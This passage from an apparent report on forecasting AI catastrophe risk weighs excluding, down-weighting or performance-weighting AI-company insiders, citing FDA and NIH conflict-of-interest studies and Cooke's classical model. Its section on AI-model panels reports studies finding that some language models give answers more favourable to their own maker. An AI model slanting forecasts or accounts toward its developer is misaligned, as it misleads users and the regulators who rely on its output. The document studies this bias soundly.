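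Amodei nevertheless said publicly that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. Redwood Research notes that he had an incentive to claim success and to make AI progress look fast. A financial interest can thus affect how a forecast is scored as well as the forecast itself. Anyone who scores insiders needs results from a source that the insiders don't control.

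Redwood Research reads Amodei's words as a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Redwood had expected otherwise, and estimates that its own forecast gave the actual result slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did, a difference of a little over one bit. Under Todd's rule, Amodei's forecast would have had until September 2026 to come true. By autumn 2026, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, so the actual share could be close to 90% or well below it.

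AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one hit was from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, who had bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

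The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, and those with the shortest deadlines tend to fail first, so its record is probably harsher than a fair sample. Three of the six open predictions were on track. Grading loosely worded predictions also takes a lot of judgment. The site counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own claim that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate. The site's fourth miss is a 2016 prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The site graded him on the number of radiologists, which rose by 17%, but demand for radiologists can grow even if software reads scans better than they do.

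### Knowledge or optimism

Todd's ranking is weak evidence for giving insiders extra weight, because it covers a single period of fast progress, in which high forecasts would have done well whatever the reason for them. Suppose three forecasters know nothing about AI, and the first always predicts that a measure will grow by 10% in a year, the second 30% and the third 60%. The third wins if the measure grows by 50%, and the first wins if it grows by 15%. The same forecaster would win on every similar question that year, so a long list of wins would be little evidence of skill.

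If a forecaster's errors on n questions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the questions provide as much information about the forecaster's average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions would. For example, twenty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. His early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Company staff who had seen the next models may have known which trend was right, or they may just have been more hopeful. A better test would be whether insiders can foresee disappointments, because optimism could not explain an employee's correct prediction that the next model would barely improve.

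The leaders' record is also weak evidence about the employees an organiser is more likely to recruit. LEAP's industry members forecast much like its other experts, so as a group they probably underestimated progress on FrontierMath about as badly as the professors did. The 20 who worked for leading companies may have done better, but the published comparisons can't show this.

### Accuracy on risk

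None of these comparisons scored anyone's forecasts of AI catastrophe. The AI Digest survey came closest, with questions about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent put the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating during 2025 at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help in making such weapons.

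The OpenAI staff who ran the tests would probably have forecast these ratings better than anyone. But the ratings describe what a model could help someone do. A catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause it and safeguards that fail, and the test results contain much less information about either.

The tournament allowed a more direct check on whether accurate forecasters agree about risk, and the near-zero correlations mentioned earlier suggest that they don't. None was statistically significant, and with 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens any real correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear as 0.1, too small for the study to detect. The near-zero correlations are good evidence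 against a strong link between accuracy and high or low concern about risk, but a modest link could still exist.

One of the tournament questions that settle in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

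## Leaving insiders out of the pool

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe, so an organiser who suspects that insiders' forecasts are biased has no direct way to check. Excluding insiders avoids this problem by giving their forecasts no weight. Supporters of exclusion can argue that insiders have a stake in the answer, which can bias their forecasts by an amount the organiser doesn't know. They can add that outsiders can learn most of what insiders know in other ways, and that people will not trust a forecast that AI companies seem to control.

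### The argument and its weak points

Insiders have a stake by definition, but many outsiders have one too, and a rule based only on jobs and shares will miss them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this problem with the committees that advise it on new drugs. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, write that the FDA has acted to curb conflicts of interest among the committees' scientists. It has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies. An AI panel could similarly overlook the stake of the grant-funded professor mentioned earlier.

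A supporter of exclusion can reply that a rule may be worth having even if it misses some interests, and that it can target the largest ones. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company, but could make exceptions for smaller investments. Such a rule would exclude an engineer with $1 million in AI company shares but could admit a former employee with $5,000 in shares.

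The claim that having a stake can bias forecasts rests mainly on evidence from stock analysts. The industry members of the LEAP survey forecast much like its other experts, which counts against the claim, but a survey of that size could easily miss a bias large enough to matter. Critics of exclusion can also point out that insiders' interests could bias their forecasts in different directions, but those biases cancel only if they happen to be equally strong, and an organiser can't count on that.

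The step from "we cannot measure the bias" to "we should exclude these people" is harder to defend. Nobody has measured outsiders' biases about catastrophe either, and an organiser who excluded everyone with an unmeasured bias would have no forecasters left. The best reply compares how much each possible mistake would distort the pooled forecast. On the regulator's panel of 20, excluding five honest insiders lowers the mean from 5.8% to 5.7%. Keeping five insiders who all report 0.1% lowers it to 4.3%. Exclusion looks safer here, but only because the example assumes that insiders have no special knowledge. Giving insiders less weight could also work better than excluding them if their bias were small enough.

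How much a pool loses by excluding insiders therefore depends on whether outsiders can get the information another way. Redwood Research estimates that insiders are only about two and a half months ahead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that better risk estimates will depend partly on independent evaluation and "transparent and tiered disclosure". Under tiered disclosure, a company could, for example, show an evaluator details that it keeps from the public.

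These routes depend on what companies choose to disclose or are legally required to disclose. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 call for assessments of the most serious risks but largely leave the methods undefined. A formal assessment is also unlikely to describe how managers react when the safety team asks for a delay. Supporters of exclusion can answer that a pool makes poor use of such knowledge anyway. In the earlier benchmark example, an employee who had seen the decisive result raised the panel's mean only from 30% to 33%.

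Public trust is a separate reason to exclude insiders, since even an accurate forecast can look as if industry controlled it. Lurie and colleagues compare advisory committees with juries, from which courts often dismiss people just for having read about the case. A regulator that imposes costly rules because of a forecast will have to defend the panel that made it. But exclusion can also damage trust, because companies could dismiss the forecast as the work of people who have never trained a frontier model. Disclosing insiders' financial ties may also be enough to maintain trust. After the FDA began to publish more about its advisers' financial ties in 2002, it surveyed the audiences at committee meetings. Of those who replied, 59% were satisfied with the procedures for handling conflicts of interest and 11% were dissatisfied. However, people who attend drug meetings aren't typical of the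 public, and some work for the industry.

The argument for excluding insiders is much stronger for a question about catastrophe by 2050 than for a benchmark question that closes next month, because inside information helps less with the distant question and no result will come in time to reveal a biased forecast.

### Bias and expertise in the same reviewers

Excluding insiders makes sense only if their bias does more harm than losing their expertise would. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured the effects of both bias and expertise in the same reviewers, scientists who score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area can judge the proposal better, but may also favour it. The paper found that the benefits of reviewers' expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

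An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the method in detail. It covers 93,558 NIH grant applications from 1992 to 2005. Li needed to measure the quality of every application, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they publish it even if they get no money. Li therefore looked for papers that matched each application and appeared too soon after the review for a grant to have affected them. She then counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

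Li treated a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would be misleading. Permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms, have more influence than temporary members with similar scientific records. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equally many reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. These applicants were about equally good, but some had a larger number of influential reviewers from their own area.

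Bias and expertise have different effects on funding. Bias raises a related applicant's chance by the same amount whatever the quality of the proposal. Expertise makes the decision depend more on quality, which helps good applicants and hurts weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = a + b × P + c × Q × R + d × Q + controls,

where P is the number of related permanent reviewers, Q is the application's quality, and R is 1 if at least one permanent reviewer is related and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures bias and c measures expertise. The controls include the total number of related reviewers and the applicant's past record.

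Li found that related reviewers brought both bias and better judgment of quality. Each additional related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.1%. Bias accounted for about 0.5 points of this, as much as an applicant would gain from roughly 70 extra citations. The evidence for better judgment is that an extra 100 citations went with a rise of 1.09 points in the chance of funding if a permanent reviewer was related, compared with 0.67 points if none was.

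To weigh one effect against the other, Li estimated what the committees would have funded if they had treated related applicants as unrelated. She kept the number of grants at each meeting the same and ranked the applications again without either effect, which changed the status of about 2,500 applications. The new set of grants was less biased but produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3%.

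The net benefit is small, and it comes from a simulation, since the NIH did not remove these reviewers. It is still good evidence against assuming that neutral judges make better decisions. But in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that in financial regulation the harm from bias may well outweigh the benefits of expertise. She also says that scientists who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less work into their research and applications, a harm that her figures don't include. Outsiders on a forecasting panel might likewise put in less effort if they thought company staff would decide the result.

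### Drug committees and the effect of removing members

NIH reviewers mostly favour their own field, while the FDA's advisers may have money at stake. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Seventy-six meetings included an analysable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug.

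Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the people with conflicts of interest. The result was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4. The typical shift was about three votes. But the recount did not change the majority at any meeting, partly because many votes were unanimous or nearly so.

Excluding conflicted members can change the result of a close vote, as it would have at a 2005 meeting outside the study's period. A committee was considering whether three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, should stay on the market. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The regulator's AI panel is also close to its threshold, with a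 median of 5.5% and a trigger at 5%.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined which ties matter, using a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The table shows members' odds of voting for the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review), relative to those of members without ties. The last column converts these into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor.

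| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Members with ties to several companies showed no clear bias, perhaps because what helps one company may hurt another. A panel forecasting AI risk could apply this finding to questions about which company will lead, since a person with shares in all of them has little reason to favour any. The finding is less useful for questions about catastrophe, because new safety rules could hurt every frontier company at once, and holding shares in all of them would not remove the conflict of interest.

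Excluding people can also have unintended effects. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader one. They also studied an act of Congress that in effect excluded members with conflicts, and found that average expertise then fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often.

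### Why catastrophe forecasts are different

Li could show that the benefit of expertise outweighed the harm from bias because she could count citations. No similar measure exists for forecasts of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is too unlike past events for us to estimate its probability from them. If so, neither insiders nor outsiders have a sound basis for their forecasts. This argument counts against using the pooled number as a trigger at all, whoever is on the panel.

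Expertise also covers less of the question in AI forecasting than in NIH review. A neurotoxicologist who reads a neurotoxicology proposal is judging work in their own field, while an AI engineer who forecasts a catastrophe by 2050 also has to predict laws, wars and the behaviour of other companies. The 2% to 3% benefit from expertise at the NIH would probably be smaller here.

AI insiders' biases may also be harder to cancel out. NIH reviewers each favour their own area, so a committee with many specialities has biases in many directions, but staff at competing AI companies could share an interest in avoiding regulation. NIH and FDA committees also discuss a case before they vote, which lets members with special knowledge inform the others. In a pool of separate forecasts, the organiser may get only a number from the insider.

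### Evidence without a vote

Organisers can take insiders' evidence without counting their forecasts. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, does something similar when it decides whether something causes cancer. Under its rules, people who have critical knowledge and a conflict of interest can take part as "invited specialists". They join the discussions but don't write the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

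Panels that estimate earthquake hazards are a closer match for AI, because they too must put probabilities on rare disasters. In 1997, a US group called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published guidelines for studies of sites such as nuclear plants. The guidelines separate proponents, who argue for a particular scientific model, from evaluators, who question the proponents and decide how much weight each model deserves. The same scientist can take both roles at different times, but has to make clear which one applies. An AI company's safety lead could argue that its safeguards will work, a critic could argue that they will fail, and outsiders could then make the forecasts.

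*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a similar division for AI risk. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the groups independent. Insiders would be useful in the first group because they know how systems fail in practice, and they would not also judge how likely their own stories are.

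Another option is to exclude people only from the votes that affect them. The AHA/ACC's *Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016) lists each panel member's commercial ties and the sections on which that member could not vote. The panel's vice-chair, who had ownership interests in two companies, did not vote on several sections. A panel on AI risk could let a chip designer who owns AI company shares forecast chip supply but not the chance of catastrophe.

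The benchmark example shows how much a non-voting role can add. If the model reaches the score, a panel without the employee gets a Brier score of 0.49, and a panel that averages in the employee's number gets 0.45. If the employee instead describes the result and the outsiders raise their forecasts to 90%, the panel gets 0.01 without counting the employee's forecast. This works only if the employer lets the employee speak.

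People without a vote can still mislead voters. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, as those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting.

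An insider's testimony could distort a forecast more than their vote would. If an insider joins 15 outsiders and reports 0% instead of an honest 5%, the mean falls by 0.3 percentage points. It falls by a full point if the insider has no vote but persuades each of the 15 to lower their forecast by one point. An organiser who uses non-voting insiders should disclose the insiders' interests, ask them for facts that others can check, and invite people who disagree with them.

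The EU's AI Act excludes insiders from its scientific panel but gives the panel a way to get information from companies. Article 68 requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. This rule covers far more companies than the frontier developers, but it sets no limit on shareholdings and no waiting period for former employees. Experts must also publish a declaration of interests. The panel can warn the EU's AI Office about dangerous models and ask the European Commission to demand information from a company. The panel doesn't produce pooled forecasts, but a forecasting panel with similar powers would lose much less by excluding insiders.

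### Bans on insider trading in prediction markets

Prediction markets have also moved towards excluding insiders, who may take money from traders who could not have known the answer. This differs from the concern about panels, where insiders may distort the forecast. US commodities law forbids people to trade on information they have misused in breach of a duty, such as an employer's secrets. Kalshi, an American exchange, also prohibits trading on material non-public information. AI companies enforce their own rules as well. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket.

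The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop prediction markets, defends insider trading in them. These markets are meant to produce accurate prices, and insiders have the information that makes the prices accurate. If a company wants to keep its secrets, it can forbid its staff to trade, just as it forbids them to talk to journalists. Other traders may leave if they keep losing to insiders, but Hanson's market design reduces this problem because a sponsor pays for the information.

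In that design, called the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q earns b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where the sponsor chooses b. With b at $1,000, an employee who moves the benchmark question from 30% to 95% earns $1,153 if the model reaches the score and loses $2,639 if it doesn't. An employee who is 95% sure expects to gain about $960. If nobody trades against them, the market's forecast stays at 95%, while the panel's mean was 33%. Banning insiders therefore removes far more information from a market than from a panel.

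Hanson's argument works best for questions like this one, where the answer comes soon. A market on human extinction could never pay the winners.

### A panel of AI models

An organiser who wants no company staff on a panel could use AI models instead of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in September 2026. It uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and gives new probabilities with a short explanation every week. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

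The table compares AIRO's first published forecasts with those of LEAP's experts, who had answered a similar question in May and June.

| Catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

With a trigger at 5% for 2050, AIRO's forecast would start the regulator's new policy, but the experts' forecast would not. However, AIRO's panel may not be free of company influence. OpenAI made two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic made the other two, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The models aren't insiders as defined here, because they have no salary or shares, but companies with a great deal at stake trained them and can train their successors differently.

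The median forecast depends heavily on which company's models are counted. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The four-model median of 6% is the average of the middle two forecasts, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so each of those must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. The median would be between 3% and 4.5% for Anthropic's two models, which is below the trigger, and between 6% and 7.5% for OpenAI's two, which is above it. This gap doesn't show that either company influenced its models' forecasts, and Anthropic's own two models differ by at least 3 points.

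There is some evidence that models favour their makers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and a Gemini model leaned slightly against Google. Many of the biases in the study were small. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results do not rank companies fairly.

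OpenAI's models did worse in a different test. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek were more favourable when the story concerned their own maker. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. A model that plays down a scandal won't necessarily play down the risk of extinction, but answers about either can affect its maker's reputation.

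Organisers can test models in ways that would be impossible with people. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had just been given. AIRO could therefore ask the same model for a forecast several times, each time naming a different company as the model's developer, and see whether the forecast changed. This would reveal a bias towards a particular company, but not a bias that all the companies had trained into their models.

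Pooling several models may also remove less error than pooling several people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question had no deadline, so the answers aren't comparable with AIRO's. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers had answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys of experts. If the errors of AIRO's four models had a correlation of 0.8, the four would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

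Insiders' opinions can enter such a pool indirectly, through the interviews and surveys that the models read. For example, AIRO's models can find Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, and nobody can say exactly how much it affects their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But two months earlier, three of the institute's researchers had reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) that more capable models made worse forecasts on problems that combine accelerating growth with a small chance of a sudden break in the trend. AI risk may well be a problem of this kind, and AIRO selects its models by capability.

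## Weighting insiders by their track record

An organiser who excludes every insider loses the accurate forecasters along with the biased ones. With enough past scores, the organiser can instead weight each person by how well they have forecast, whether or not they are an insider.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-tested way to turn past scores into weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Researchers and government agencies have used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that each forecaster answers target questions, whose answers the organiser cannot look up, and test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For each question, the forecaster gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer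 has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the actual shares over N test questions are s₁ to s₄, the organiser computes

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

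This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move further from those the forecaster's ranges imply. The calibration score is the probability that a forecaster with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. The organiser reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. To illustrate the scale roughly, a forecaster with accurate ranges should expect one answer in ten to fall below the low value or above the high one. On ten questions, the chance of three or more such misses is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%.

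The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each test question, the organiser finds the interval that contains everyone's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If a forecaster's four ranges take up shares r₁ to r₄ of that interval, their information on the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

and the score is the average over all test questions.

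The organiser multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. The organiser then divides each remaining product by their total so that the weights add up to 100%. The cut-off is the one that gives the pool the highest product of the two scores on the test questions. Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands and information scores by a factor of only about three.

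### One insider and two outsiders

Suppose an insider and two outsiders forecast ten benchmark scores. Each question's interval runs from 0 to 100 points, everyone's ranges lie near the middle, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| | Insider | Outsider A | Outsider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points between low and high values | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| True answers in the four ranges | 4, 5, 1, 0 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 4, 2 |
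| Calibration | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Information | 1.76 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Weight | 0% | 52% | 48% |

The insider expected higher scores than the models achieved, so four answers fell below the low value and none above the high one. Even without the cut-off, the insider would get a weight of only 0.5%.

If the insider then puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, outsider A at 4% and outsider B at 8%, the ordinary mean is 4.3%. Weighting the forecasters by their record on the ten benchmark questions raises the mean to 5.9%, above the regulator's 5% trigger.

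The insider may still have been the most accurate of the three. Suppose the true scores differed from the insider's middle values by −9.5, −7, −6, −5.5, −4.5, −3.5, −3, −2, −1 and +2 points. The insider's typical error would then be 5 points, compared with about 12 for someone whose 40-point ranges are accurate. The insider loses all influence for claiming too much precision, because weights in the classical model depend on how well people describe their own uncertainty.

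Real panels produce equally lopsided weights. Colson and Cooke describe nine experts who estimated what invasive species cost the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and two of them got all the weight. The weighted pool scored 0.93 for calibration on the test questions, against 0.044 for an equally weighted one. In 15 of 33 studies, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert. Only 87 of the 320 experts in those studies had a calibration score above 0.05. Most of the studies were on subjects unrelated to AI, such as volcanoes and public health, so an insider's poor score does not by itself show that an employer has influenced them.

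### The dispute over new questions

The 0.93 is too favorable because the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result. To test the model on questions that weren't used to set the weights, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

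Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against the model. Suppose a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%, so they have equal weights. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, and the pool then gives the removed tail a 32% chance when it should give 50%. Removing a question always favours whoever judged it badly. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, instead split the questions in 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

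Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, ran a much larger test with every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, applied the same approach to 33 newer studies. They set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26 studies. The advantage was much smaller on new questions, where the performance-weighted pool's product of calibration and information was typically 1.4 times that of the equal-weighted pool, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that set the weights.

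*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) raised the count to 42 wins in 49 studies. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools won by giving narrower ranges, even though their calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5).

The update also compared single best guesses. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted pool's and 1.46 times as large as the equal-weighted pool's. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, and weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth.

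Some experts really are better than others, though. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the real panels' differences in performance. They would have done so if those differences were due to luck or a bad day.

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that performance weights help on questions similar to the test questions. Cooke was involved in most of the favourable studies and has an interest in the method's success because he invented it, but the data are public and Eggstaff and colleagues reached a similar result. Performance weights have been less successful in other fields. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), on surveys of inflation forecasters, describes equal weights as difficult to beat in practice.

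Clemen also asked whether the model encourages honesty on each question, and critics say it can reward experts who manipulate their values. Someone with 20 test questions could choose absurd values so that one answer falls below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. They would get a perfect calibration score without knowing anything about the subject. Their information score would be low, but it counts for less than calibration.

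### Rewarding forecasters who improve the crowd

A forecaster can be less accurate than the others and still improve the pool. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore weight forecasters in proportion to how much including them improves the pool's average score. Those who make it worse get no weight.

Suppose 60% of the events in a long series of questions happen. Two outsiders always say 40% and an insider always says 90%. The insider has the worst Brier score, 0.33 against 0.28. But the mean of all three forecasts, 57%, scores 0.24, while the outsiders' mean alone scores 0.28. The insider's contribution is therefore positive, because the insider's overestimate offsets the outsiders' underestimate. Budescu and Chen note that forecasters can be biased as long as they have relevant information.

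In the first study in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events, and contribution weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual scores. Contribution weights may work less well in a small panel. In the three-person example, the insider's contribution is so much larger than the outsiders' that the insider would get 93% of the weight. The pooled forecast would be 87%, much further from 60% than the plain mean. Insiders' errors also help only while outsiders err in the other direction, so they wouldn't help if both groups underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters did until recently.

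### Separating a lean from what someone knows

A single score cannot distinguish an ignorant forecaster from a well-informed one who leans in one direction. Satopää and colleagues' model separates bias from noise and also measures information, meaning how closely a person's forecasts move with the outcome. When they applied it to pooling methods, they found that prediction markets and some other complex methods, unlike simple averaging, reduce bias and extract more information.

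The distinction matters for insiders because an organiser can subtract a steady bias but cannot supply information that a forecaster lacks. In the benchmark example, the insider's forecasts were on average 4 points too high, which accounts for 16 of the 25.6 points of mean squared error, or about 63%. Subtracting 4 points from every forecast would raise the insider's calibration score from 0.002 to 0.83 and the insider's weight from zero to 67%. The weighted forecast of catastrophe would then fall from 5.9% to 2.6%, well below the trigger.

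*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives an example that supports the same point. Two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains after a forecast of 45% or less and always rains after one of 55% or more. The second expert is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke considers this the wrong ranking and uses the example to criticise scores such as Brier's. But an organiser who knew the second expert's record could replace every low forecast with 0% and every high one with 100%, and would be right on all 1,000 days.

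Correcting for an insider's lean works only if the lean stays the same. An insider who learns that the organiser subtracts 4 points can add 4 points to every forecast. An insider's lean on benchmark scores is also weak evidence of their lean on catastrophe, because the first may come from enthusiasm about the technology, while fear of regulation could push the second the other way. And if progress is slow for a year, everyone who expected the usual pace will seem to lean high. Comparing insiders with outsiders on the same questions removes a surprise that affected both groups equally and leaves the difference between their leans.

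### Too few questions

Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.18 and another's is 0.20, and the gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.15/√n, so it takes 225 questions for a gap of 0.02 to be twice the standard error. Even with 225 questions, the observed gap would be that large only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 440 questions. With the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament, a gap would have to be at least about 0.05 to be twice the standard error.

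Other estimates of the number of questions needed vary with the task. *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, says that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the public data on experts' performance.

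The classical model can pick out very bad forecasters with fewer questions because it detects large differences. Cooke compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five test questions and 14% of the time with ten. Most organisers would accept those error rates, but few insiders are likely to be that much worse or better than the other panellists.

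These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions are not. If the gap between two forecasters' scores on one question had a correlation of just 0.05 with the gap on any other, 225 questions would provide as much information as 18 independent ones, and no number of questions would provide more than 20 independent ones. An organiser would learn more from questions spread over several years and subjects than from another hundred questions about benchmarks.

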